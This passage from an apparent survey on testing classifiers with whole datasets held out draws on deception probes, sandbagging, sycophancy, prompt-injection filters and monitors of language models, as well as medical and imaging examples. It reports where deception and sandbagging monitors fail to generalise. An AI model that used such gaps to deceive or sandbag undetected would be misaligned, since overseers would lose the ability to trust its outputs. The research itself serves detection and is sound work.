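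Probes trained on role-play had AUCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. Reversing their scores would give AUCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody would know to do this without labelled examples of sandbagging.

These results do not refute the AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 that Apollo Research reported for its own probes on the 70B model. The small models were processing another model's lies, which may leave weaker traces than their own lies would. The role-play data are free conversation while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the test changed the format along with the kind of lie.

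The information needed for transfer may be present even when a probe fails to use it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes tests of Llama-3.1-8B probes on three held-out deception datasets. Each probe was restricted to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, probes did nearly as well on a new dataset as probes trained on it. When a language model chose the components by judging example texts, the probes recovered 78% of the shortfall on an insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging.

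In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both good and bad transfer. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B that were trained on one kind of statement had AUCs above 0.95 on that kind and also worked well on the other four. A language model wrote the statements for four of the five kinds, so a common style may have made this transfer easier.

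The same probes had AUCs of about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie. One is sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims, for example, to have a doctorate in mathematics. In the other, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and, debatably, counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A perfect detector of false statements would score 0 on this second dataset, so 0.55 means the probes detected neither falsehood nor dishonesty as the researchers defined it. The failure on sycophancy is more worrying, because most people would agree that those answers are dishonest, and language models do give them in ordinary use.

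The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is much larger than the 8 to 17 points for prompt attacks, but Ying and colleagues trained each of these probes on a single domain, while Fomin trained on 16 datasets at a time. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did well on every one, which is evidence that a single linear probe can detect all these kinds of lie. But that probe had trained on examples of each kind, so this was not a held-out test. A developer who faces a new kind of lie has no such examples.

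Further training can widen the gap too. Ying and colleagues compared the 70B model before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy before this training and 0.62 after it. Developers may therefore need to repeat the held-out test after they update a model.

### Hallucinations and unanswerable questions

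Dubanowska and colleagues trained five hallucination detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. All five used the activations of Llama-2-7B. One of them was SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023.

| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
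| Classifier on SAE features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

Subtracting one column from the other exaggerates the effect of the new dataset, because differences in hallucination rates between RAGTruth's three tasks inflate the first column. On question answering, the RAGTruth task closest to SQuAD, the linear probe scored 0.690, or 0.572 with the settings that had worked best on all three tasks together. A probe trained on that task scored 0.509 on SQuAD. The loss from changing datasets is therefore between 6 and 18 points, rather than the 28 found by subtracting the columns.

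A detector without trained weights can still depend on the dataset used to tune its settings. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on a second hallucination dataset and got an AUC of 0.622 with settings tuned on that dataset, but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

A related task is to detect whether a question can be answered. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained linear probes that were right 85% to 90% of the time on SQuAD questions, some of which the passage does not answer. The probes also worked well on equations, where they had to detect a missing variable. Both tasks can be settled from the text. The probes did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, which count as answerable only if the language model has heard of the person.

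### Cases where transfer held

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect those that could lead to significant harm, then tested them on real-world data from other sources. According to an abstract of the work, the mean AUC was above 0.91, about the same as for medium-sized language models used as monitors, and the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute. Stylistic quirks of the synthetic data are unlikely to have helped on real data from several sources, so this is good evidence that a probe can work on new datasets.

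At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, which is still a modest success for a filter that has to work alone. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. Probes may also transfer more easily on this task than on deception, since some words signal high stakes in almost any context. On one of the test datasets, probes that relied on the single highest-scoring token did nearly as well as the more consistent designs.

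A perfect transfer score can be weak evidence that a probe generalizes. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts per topic, and tested each probe on the other two topics. The AUC was 1.000 in all six tests. But every lie came from a prompt inviting the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected only the invitation would also have scored 1.000. The three datasets were effectively one domain for testing transfer, because they differed in topic but shared the same template.

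Nyoma then ran a better test, in which the probe trained on lies from the fiction game and faced lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse. The mean AUC was 0.873 when both sets of lies came from the same family of language models and 0.821 when they came from different families. Some of the signal therefore survived a change of template. (These probes used a different representation of the activations, so the fall from 1.000 is not a clean measure of what the template contributed.)

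Prompt length may explain part of the remaining signal, because the prompts used to elicit lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts in the fiction-game data to the same length, transfer between two of the model families still gave AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The AUC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding seems to disturb Phi-3's activations, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

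### Other fields

The same pattern appears outside AI safety. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade language learners' essays, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades by weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. All their probes together averaged 0.587 with a random split and 0.379 with a whole collection held out.

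They also trained a simple model that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words. Its kappa fell from 0.446 in the random split to 0.336 on new collections. The probes' advantage over this model fell from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the activations had added did not carry over. But five of the nine collections are the only ones in their language, so holding one of them out also removed its language from the training data. The gap would probably be smaller for a new collection of essays in a language already in the training data.

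*Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme gap. The paper's classifiers used features from three existing vision models to distinguish acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) in images of blood cells. All the ALL training images came from one dataset and all the AML training images from another. With a random split, every classifier recognised at least 99.7% of the ALL cells. On held-out datasets, two of the classifiers recognised none of the 130 ALL cells and the third recognised three.

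Overall accuracy on the held-out images was still between 91% and 96%, because 3,294 of the 3,424 cells were AML. Zamora and colleagues think the classifiers had learned the backgrounds of the images, which were artificial in the ALL training data and natural in the held-out ALL data. The same vision models did better at separating leukaemic cells from healthy ones, a task that had four training datasets. On a held-out dataset with equal numbers of each, accuracy ranged from 63% to 89%, and the vision model built for blood cells did best.

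## Holding out whole datasets, step by step, and how accurate the estimate is

A developer can hold out a few datasets once or each dataset in turn. Random cross-validation runs alongside either design.

### A fixed holdout

Take a developer with 17 datasets who can spare three of them.

1. Choose the three datasets before training anything, and put them away.
2. Pool the other 14 and run random five-fold cross-validation on them. This takes five training runs.
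3. Train one classifier on all 14 datasets, with the same settings.
4. Score that classifier on each of the three held-out datasets.

The procedure takes six training runs, however many datasets there are. The developer can ship the classifier from step 3, which has a score on new datasets, or train a seventh classifier on all 17 datasets. The seventh will probably be a little better, but nobody can test it on an unseen dataset until another one becomes available.

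*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a variant that withholds attack types instead of datasets. The detector classified every prompt correctly on a random tenth of its training pool, but its accuracy was 75.5% on a test set in which most attacks belonged to three withheld types. The random test was very easy because the prompts came from shared templates, and 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt.

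The main weakness of a fixed holdout is that the score depends on which datasets the developer set aside. In the 29-dataset study by David and colleagues, the simplest linear probe correctly classified 97.5% of SafeGuard but only 0.4% of APIGen-MT. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, so an average over three datasets would still have a standard error of about 16 points.

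### Leave-one-dataset-out

LODO uses all 17 datasets for testing.

1. Run random five-fold cross-validation on the whole pool.
2. Leave out one dataset, train a classifier on the other 16, and record its output for every example in the dataset left out.
3. Do the same for each of the other datasets, starting each time from an untrained classifier.
4. Compute the score within each held-out dataset, over all the recorded outputs together, or both.
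5. Train a final classifier on all 17 datasets and ship it.

This takes 5 + 17 + 1 = 23 training runs. The 17 classifiers from steps 2 and 3 are not used again, so the developer has to assume that their score also applies to the final classifier.

In both designs, "training" includes every step that learns from the data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Model validation in machine learning* against choosing features or rescaling inputs before splitting the data. If a developer rescales the activations by their average over all 17 datasets, the held-out dataset has already influenced the classifier.

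The compute LODO needs depends on how much each training run takes. Fomin reports that each run took minutes for a linear probe. The compute-heavy step, running the language model over 105,000 prompts, happens only once, because leaving out a dataset does not change the activations of the others. The number of runs multiplies when there are many versions of the classifier to test. David and colleagues compared five probe designs on 29 datasets, which makes 145 runs. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan had 255 combinations of settings and nine collections of essays, so they trained 2,295 essay-grading probes.

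LODO may take too much compute if each run retrains a large language model. A compromise is to sort the 17 datasets into five groups and leave out one group at a time. That takes five runs instead of 17 and still tests every dataset, but each classifier trains on only 13 or 14 datasets. Choosing settings and reporting a score from the same datasets requires a second loop inside the first, which takes far more training runs.

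### What random folds still contribute

Random cross-validation is a quick first check. If a classifier does badly on new examples from its own training datasets, which is an easier test than LODO, the developer should look for a bug, bad labels or uninformative inputs before doing the 17 LODO runs.

Cross-validation with random folds can also detect small differences between versions of a classifier on data from known sources. In the 29-dataset study, the linear probe's AUC barely varied between random folds, so a change of 0.001 would stand out, whereas on held-out datasets it would be lost in the variation between datasets. This helps a company that will keep receiving data from the same sources, but it helps much less when every version scores close to 100%. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that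 it is being tested. For the probes with the usual training data, the researchers skipped the validation split and tested on datasets with a different format, because a probe could reach nearly 100% on the validation split from the format of the prompts.

Estimates from random folds are not always so precise. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect movements of 12 facial muscle groups in video of people's faces. They split one dataset by person into three folds, and repeated this with four random splits. They measured F1, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of flags that are correct. For a typical movement, F1 had a 95% margin of ±0.065 between folds. For the rarest movements it varied far more, in one case from 0.10 to 0.32.

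Hinduja and colleagues point out that published methods on this dataset differ by only 0.041 in average F1, so their ranking may be noise. The warning is fair, but comparing that difference with the 0.065 margin probably overstates the problem. The margin applies to one movement in one fold, while a published score averages over all the movements and folds, which cancels some of the noise.

The last use of random folds is as the baseline for the gap, which helps to tell poor transfer from a hard task.

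### Reading the two scores together

| Random folds | Held-out datasets | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The classifier has learned something that transfers to datasets like these | Check that the datasets really differ from each other |
| High | Low | It relies on features of its training datasets, or the new labels follow other rules | Look for shortcuts and compare the labelling rules |
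| Low | Low | The task is hard, the labels are noisy or the inputs lack the necessary information | Improve the inputs or labels first |
| Low | High | The held-out dataset is easier than the training data, or has leaked into it | Check for duplicates and compare class balance |

Fomin's datasets with an official test portion show three of these patterns. SafeGuard was high on both tests, jayavibhav was high and then low, and deepset was fairly low on both. The remaining pattern, low and then high, is rarer. Leinonen and colleagues saw a mild case when they trained a logistic regression on heart recordings from one American hospital. Its average AUC on the other four sources was 0.8 points higher than in cross-validation at that hospital.

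A pooled cross-validation score is a crude guide to the difficulty of any one dataset, because it averages over all of them. *SOAK* (Hocking, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more careful comparison. It divides each dataset into folds and tests three classifiers on the same fold, so differences in test difficulty don't affect the comparison. One classifier trains on the rest of that dataset ("same"), one only on the other datasets ("other"), and one on both ("all"). If "other" does as well as "same", the classifier transfers to this dataset. If both do badly, the dataset is hard. If "all" beats "same", pooling the datasets is worthwhile.

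With 17 datasets and five folds, this takes 3 × 17 × 5 = 255 training runs, or 175 if each fold's "all" classifier is trained once and reused for every test dataset. The method is useful only if each dataset contains both classes, because a "same" classifier trained on a dataset of only attacks can score 100% by flagging everything.

### What the held-out score estimates

Geras and Sutton proved that splitting folds by source gives an unbiased estimate of the error on a new source. They assumed that the sources are independent draws from one population, that the developer knows which source each example came from, and that all sources have the same number of examples.

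The proof is short. Let eᵢ be the error on dataset i for a classifier trained on the other K − 1. The LODO estimate is the average

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) / K

Because the datasets are independent draws from the same population, it makes no difference on average which one is left out, and every eᵢ has the same expected value. The expected value of the whole average therefore equals the expected value of e_K alone. And e_K is the error on a fresh draw from the population after training on K − 1 other draws. If R_new(m) stands for the expected error on a new dataset after training on m datasets, then

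E[LODO estimate] = R_new(K − 1)

This holds for any kind of classifier.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the datasets being independent draws from a population. But researchers build prompt datasets rather than sampling them at random, and they often imitate earlier ones, so related datasets may have to be merged and counted as one draw. Attackers also adapt to the filters they face, so next year's attacks may come from a different population. Fomin says that LODO does not measure robustness to such attackers.

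### An objection to the definition

Afendras and Markatou made two objections to this theory. One is that real sources differ in size. This does little to weaken the proof above, which requires only that the datasets be interchangeable. If a dataset's size is treated as part of the random draw, like its distribution, the plain average of the K errors is still unbiased.

When datasets differ in size, the evaluator must choose whether to weight the average by size. Afendras and Markatou weight each source by its share of the data, which would make BIPIA count 37 times as much as HarmBench. The choice made little difference in Fomin's main experiment, where held-out accuracy was 81.8% with weights and 80.6% without.

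Their other objection is to the definition of the error. In their example, three sources have means −μ, 0 and μ, and the model is the average of its training numbers. The error on the middle source does not depend on μ, which they consider a flaw. They propose training on one source at a time, testing on another, and averaging the error over the pairs.

In the example, the average of ten numbers from one source has variance 0.1 and a new number has variance 1. These add up to 1.1, not counting the distance between the sources. That distance is μ for two of the three pairs of sources and 2μ for the outer pair, so the squared distance averages (μ² + μ² + 4μ²)/3 = 2μ².

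| Definition | Expected squared error | With μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Geras and Sutton: train on the other two sources together | 1.05 + 1.5μ² | 7.05 |
| Afendras and Markatou: train on one other source at a time | 1.1 + 2μ² | 9.1 |

Geras and Sutton's definition is better for someone who pools datasets. The model predicts the middle source well after training on both outer ones, which is one reason to pool data. Afendras and Markatou's error applies to a developer who has only one training dataset, as in the tests that trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging. They also assume that the new example comes from one of the K known sources, so their error does not cover a new source.

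### Why the estimate may be pessimistic

LODO estimates R_new(K − 1), but the final classifier trains on all K datasets. Training on more datasets usually lowers the error, so the estimate tends to be too high.

A simple example illustrates the size of this bias. Suppose each source has its own mean, drawn from a population with variance 1, and supplies very many numbers with variance 1 around that mean. The model again predicts the average of its training data. After training on m sources, its expected squared error on a new source is 2 + 1/m. With K = 3, the held-out estimate is 2.5, which is 7% higher than the final model's true value of 2.33. With K = 17, the estimate is only 0.2% too high.

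Real classifiers can lose more than this when a dataset is held out, because it may be the only one of its kind. David and colleagues' probes failed on APIGen-MT when it was held out, but a final probe trained on it would presumably handle similar conversations much better. Leinonen and colleagues add that more folds can remove this bias in random cross-validation but not when whole datasets are held out, because each extra fold would require a new source. They suggest that the estimate could be quite pessimistic with data from only two or three hospitals, but argue that pessimism is still safer than optimism for a medical classifier.

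The held-out score isn't always pessimistic, however. Training on an extra dataset can make a classifier worse on new data, and the score is too optimistic when the datasets resemble each other.

Changes in the training data's class balance can lower the estimate further. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied test sets of a single example. Leaving out a positive example makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, and leaving out a negative one makes them slightly more common. Many classifiers shift their predictions towards the average of their training labels, so they give held-out positives slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

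Austin and colleagues did not study holding out whole datasets. In their simulations, the effect shrank as the test sets grew, but holding out a dataset with only one class shifts the class balance of the training data much more than holding out a random group of examples. The malicious share of Fomin's pool falls from 47% to 41% without Mosscap and rises to 52% without Dolly. Fomin weights the two classes equally, which should remove most of the effect. Austin and colleagues instead delete training examples of the class opposite to the held-out examples until the balance is the same in every run. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81.

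### How far off one estimate can be

An unbiased estimate is right on average, over many imaginary pools of datasets. A developer has one pool, so the spread matters too.

Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the held-out AUC of 0.912. This interval treats the 105,034 prompts as independent. It measures how much the AUC might change with new prompts from the same 17 datasets, but it is far too narrow for a claim about a new dataset. Baygin and colleagues describe a similar problem with brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the classifier is meant for new people. By the same reasoning, Fomin has a sample of 17 datasets for estimating performance on new ones.

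A rough standard error for new datasets is the standard deviation of the scores across held-out datasets, divided by the square root of the number of datasets. The last-token probe of David and colleagues had a mean AUC of 0.814 over seven mixed datasets, with a standard error of about 0.06, so two standard errors either way give a range from 0.69 to 0.94. This range is approximate because the seven classifiers shared most of their training data and seven is a small sample.

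Geras and Sutton showed that no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of the held-out estimate, just as earlier work had shown for random folds. The variance depends on how strongly errors on different examples are correlated. A single pool is enough to measure how often two examples are both misclassified, but not to tell whether this happens because their errors are correlated or because errors are common. Telling these apart would require several independent pools.

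Geras and Sutton therefore proposed a biased estimator that did well in their tests on Amazon reviews. For K datasets of M examples each, it is

variance ≈ (2 / K²M) · (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_K²)

where sₖ² is the variance of the individual errors within dataset k. This is twice what one would compute if all the errors were independent. With ten datasets of 1,000 examples and an error rate of 20% in each, every sₖ² is 0.16, and the standard deviation of the estimate comes to about 0.6 points.

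That number doesn't include the variation from the choice of product categories, because Geras and Sutton measured how much the estimate changed when they drew new reviews from the same categories. If the error rates of the ten datasets had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for a new dataset would be nearly 5 points, eight times larger. Collecting more prompts from the same datasets would barely reduce it.

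LODO has no random split, so rerunning it with a linear probe gives exactly the same score. This makes results easy to reproduce but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about new datasets.

### A direct test on electrocardiograms

One can test the theory by making both estimates and comparing them with the results on a source that neither has used. Leinonen and colleagues did this with their heart recordings from five sources. Their classifiers had to assign each recording any of 17 labels, including irregular rhythms and a normal one.

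They set one source aside as the final test. On the other four, they ran random four-fold cross-validation and also left out each source in turn, so both methods had four folds. Then they trained a final model on all four sources and measured its AUC on the fifth. They repeated this with each source as the final test.

They tested four types of model. Two were neural networks, a residual network and a transformer, both based on leading entries in a 2020 competition. These took the recordings themselves as input. The other two, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), used 20 measurements from each recording plus the patient's age and sex.

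For each final test, the error of an estimate is the cross-validation AUC minus the AUC on the fifth source. A positive error means that cross-validation was too optimistic. Leinonen and colleagues report the mean error, the standard deviation (SD) of the five errors, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which combines the two:

RMSE = √(mean error² + SD²)

The table gives these in points of AUC, averaged over the 17 labels so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

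| Model | Folds | Mean error | SD | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Random | 11.2 | 11.3 | 15.9 |
| Residual network | By source | −0.6 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Transformer | Random | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Transformer | By source | −3.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Logistic regression | By source | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| XGBoost | Random | 6.8 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
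| XGBoost | By source | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

They also computed a single AUC over all the labels together, which gives common labels more influence.

| Model | Folds | Mean error | SD | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Random | 12.6 | 6.1 | 14.0 |
| Residual network | By source | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Transformer | Random | 6.2 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Transformer | By source | −2.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
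| Logistic regression | Random | 18.0 | 9.4 | 20.3 |
| Logistic regression | By source | 0.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| XGBoost | Random | 8.8 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| XGBoost | By source | −0.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Random folds overestimated performance on average in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 18 points. Folds by source always had a mean error within 3 points of zero. Their estimates varied more than those from random folds in all but one comparison, XGBoost in the first table. Their RMSE was lower in all eight, though only very slightly for the transformer in the first table.

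Random folds overestimated performance even when the pool contained four sources. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on one source at a time, and five-fold cross-validation also overestimated performance in 39 of 40 comparisons, by up to 24 points.

The evidence that random folds give optimistic estimates is fairly strong, since every mean error is at least two standard errors above zero. The evidence that folds by source have no bias is weaker. Each mean comes from five final tests, and for the residual network in the first table the standard error is about 6 points, so a bias of several points in either direction is quite possible. Theory predicts that training on three sources instead of four makes the estimates pessimistic, but this shows up consistently only for the transformer.

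For a single developer, the standard deviations matter more than the means. An estimate from folds by source was typically off by 3 to 14 points, depending on the model and the type of AUC. Much of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of average performance on new hospitals would not predict the result at one particular hospital. The design also adds some variation, because an unusually hard source lowers the held-out estimate whenever it is in the pool. When that source is the final test, the estimate comes from the four easier sources and is too high.

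The experiment is a limited guide to other data. Three of the five sources, with over 70% of the recordings, are from China, so the sources may be more alike than a random set of hospitals would be. The researchers also did not tune the neural networks' settings. A LODO average over 17 datasets should be more stable than one over four, but prompt datasets may well differ from each other more than heart recordings do.

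## Choosing which datasets to hold out

Choosing which datasets to hold out means judging which new inputs matter. A developer who holds out only jailbreaks will learn how a filter handles unfamiliar jailbreaks, but not how often it blocks ordinary email. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out each dataset in turn, so the developer makes this judgment when deciding which datasets to collect and which to count as separate.

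*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses AdvBench, deepset and JailbreakBench for training and data from other sources for three tests. One test covers a broad range of jailbreaks. Another mixes injections with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts written to look like injections. The third uses Qualifire, whose benign prompts are not designed to deceive. A filter that reacts to suspicious words might do well on Qualifire and badly on NotInject, and an average over the tests would hide the problem.

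### What counts as one dataset

Two datasets with different names may come from the same source. If a developer trains on one and tests on the other, the test is easier than it looks. Fomin therefore merged Gandalf into Mosscap, which has the same standing instructions. Leinonen and colleagues also merged three pairs of heart-recording databases, including two databases from a single 2018 competition. Some of their merged sources contain recordings from several hospitals, and one contains recordings from eleven.

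Small size is a weaker reason to merge. David and colleagues report merging Scam, a set of 25 scam scenarios, with AdvBench to make the held-out results more stable. But scams are not much like AdvBench's blunt requests, and they make up under 5% of the merged dataset, so they would hardly affect the score. It would be cleaner to keep such a dataset in training or drop it. Leinonen and colleagues dropped a database of 74 half-hour recordings because only 21 had any of the diagnoses they needed.

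A shared origin between datasets is easy to miss. David and colleagues give the same download address for two of their benign programming datasets, Code Exercise and Python-Alpaca. If that isn't a typo, the two are samples of one dataset, and each was in the training data when the other was held out for testing.

Some datasets are collections of other datasets. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on nine datasets and tested them on five others, which they call "source-disjoint". But two of the five combine many public sources, and the researchers expect some overlap with the training data.

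Attack datasets may also reuse each other's requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a new test set of 850 jailbreaks, each made by inserting a harmful request into an attack template. Of these requests, 520 come from AdvBench, so the set would mostly test a classifier trained on AdvBench on familiar requests in new templates.

### Duplicates

After merging the datasets, the developer should look for prompts that appear in more than one of them. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, or about 11,000 prompts if that is a share of the whole pool. The duplicates were mostly stock phrases and email headers, and all were shared between datasets that contain only benign prompts.

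Fomin writes that leaving out whole datasets eliminates this leak, but when Dolly is held out, any copies of its data in OpenOrca stay in the training set. The held-out false positive rates are therefore probably a little too low. Fomin also expects removing the duplicates to widen the gap between the cross-validation and held-out scores. That seems right, because the cross-validation score is too close to its ceiling to change much, while the held-out score could fall.

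The simplest fix is to delete the training copy of any prompt that also appears in the held-out dataset. The developer can do this only if they can identify the duplicates. Leinonen and colleagues found 132 identical recordings in one source, but couldn't run the same check on the other four, which had no patient identifiers.

Exact matching misses prompts built from a shared template. Comparing the first 50 characters, as *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* did, is a crude check that catches many of them. Templates also make a dataset less varied than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* found that every prompt in one published family of jailbreaks made the same underlying request, and mainly the suffix varied. Testing on hundreds of these shows how a detector handles one request with many suffixes, which is why the paper built its set of 850 different requests.

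### Whether the labels mean the same thing

Differences in labelling rules between datasets can make a classifier appear to generalise poorly, so the developer should check for them before training. Leinonen and colleagues had to reconcile the codes used by one of their five sources, a hospital in Shandong, with those used by the other four.

The researchers worked with two cardiologists to match the Shandong codes to the other standard one by one. The Shandong codes separated atrial fibrillation with a fast heartbeat from that with a slow one, but the other standard did not, so the researchers merged the two into one label. They kept a diagnosis only if at least four of the five sources had 50 or more cases of it, which left 16 diagnoses and normal (sinus) rhythm. They then discarded 2,496 of the 25,770 Shandong recordings because none of the remaining labels applied.

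The researchers had to use a model to predict the sinus-rhythm label for the abnormal recordings, which made up about 40% of the Shandong recordings they kept. A classifier's score on this label therefore partly measures its agreement with that model.

Even when the codes match, doctors may have used them differently. In the source that combines hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo, atrial flutter outnumbers atrial fibrillation by 8,060 to 1,780. In the other four sources, fibrillation is 3 to 25 times as common as flutter. Patients are unlikely to differ that much between hospitals, so the labellers probably distinguished these similar disorders differently.

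*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that labels were the main problem in chest X-rays too, with poor results on new datasets coming from a shift in the labels and not in the images. It also reports that some models agreed with each other yet performed poorly. If models trained on different datasets agree with each other but not with the new labels, the developer should suspect the labels.

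Prompt filters have a similar problem, because "malicious" can describe several kinds of prompt. Fomin tested a detector from ProtectAI that caught every password-extraction attempt and none of the plain harmful requests. The detector is for prompt injections, and a plain request for bomb-making instructions contains no injection, so these misses don't show a failure to generalise.

A developer can estimate how many labels in each held-out dataset conflict with the training data's labelling rules by relabelling a random sample under those rules. If 30 of 200 labels change, about 15% of the dataset's labels conflict with the rules, give or take 5 percentage points. The developer can then correct the labels or leave the dataset out of the test.

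### One dataset or a whole category

Holding out only AdvBench tests the filter on a new collection of a familiar kind of attack, because HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, stays in the training data. To test the filter on an unfamiliar kind, the developer has to hold out both. Fomin compared the two designs on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
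|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The clearest result is the fall of 26.5 points for harmful requests. Fomin attributes it to the similarity between AdvBench and HarmBench, whose activations are closer to each other than to those of other datasets. Training a probe on one therefore helps it classify the other.

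The small fall for jailbreaks is limited evidence of generalization, because jayavibhav and Qualifire, which Fomin says also contain jailbreaks, stayed in the training data. The benign test has the same weakness, since four mixed datasets still supplied about 14,000 benign prompts to the training data. The figures in the middle column differ by up to 5 points from Fomin's main results, so a change of one point means little.

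Holding out more datasets can sometimes raise the score. Accuracy on LLMail, the set of injections in emails, rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also left out. Fomin suggests that those two datasets supplied a confusing signal, but did not test this. The average for the category still fell slightly, so accuracy on at least one of the other two must have dropped.

Researchers also categorize the same dataset differently. Hassan and colleagues list Qualifire as containing jailbreaks but no injections, while *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses it as a standard test for injections. To hold out a category properly, the developer has to read samples from every dataset and remove that kind of attack wherever it occurs.

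How much the held-out data should differ from the training data depends on what the developer expects. If next year's attacks will mostly be new versions of known ones, holding out single datasets matches those conditions more closely. If missing a new kind of attack would do great harm, the developer should hold out categories too. Engineers face the same choice when detecting faults in machines. *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) left out each known type of fault in turn, and also set aside ordinary examples of the types that remained in training. This measured how well a detector handled both new and familiar faults.

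### Measuring the distance

Using a series of test sets that differ increasingly from the training set shows how performance changes as the difference grows. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents such a series, built from 132,209 microscope images of mouse cells. Each cell contains one of seven fluorescent proteins, which the classifier has to identify. The cells grew in small wells on plates, so the researchers could control what changed from one test set to the next.

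| Test images | Error, neural network | Error, texture features with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training plates | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| Other wells on the same plates | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| New plates, grown on other days | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| New plate, another day and another microscope | 5.4% | 25.6% |

The last test differs from the training data in the most ways, but 22 of the 25 classifiers did better on it than on the one before. The mistakes also changed, with classifiers tending to confuse one type of protein with a second on the new days and with a third under the new microscope. Lu and colleagues conclude that one outside dataset may not be enough to call a classifier robust. Their results also give a reason not to rank test sets by how much they should differ from the training data.

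The SOAK comparison of Hocking and colleagues can also measure the distance between datasets, as the extra error from training on other datasets instead of the test dataset itself. When Hocking and colleagues tried this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the extra error was 78 to 85 points between MNIST and a set of clothing pictures. It was still 73 to 75 points between MNIST and EMNIST, another set of handwritten digits.

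The reason was that the EMNIST images were lying on their side. After the researchers turned them upright, the difference fell to between 37 and 39 points, so about half of the apparent distance was due to a formatting error. A similar error could occur with prompts if one dataset included the markers that separate conversation turns and another did not, so it helps to print a few examples exactly as the model receives them.

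SOAK can also show that supposedly similar data differ. In two of the eleven benchmarks with an official train/test split, the training and test sets clearly differed. A low score on an official test set may therefore be partly due to a change of domain.

SOAK needs labels and trained classifiers, so it reveals scores. Other measures use only the inputs. Hassan and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorted all the prompts into 50 clusters, and counted what share of each dataset fell into each cluster. They then compared datasets by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two datasets with cluster shares P and Q, and M = (P + Q)/2, this is

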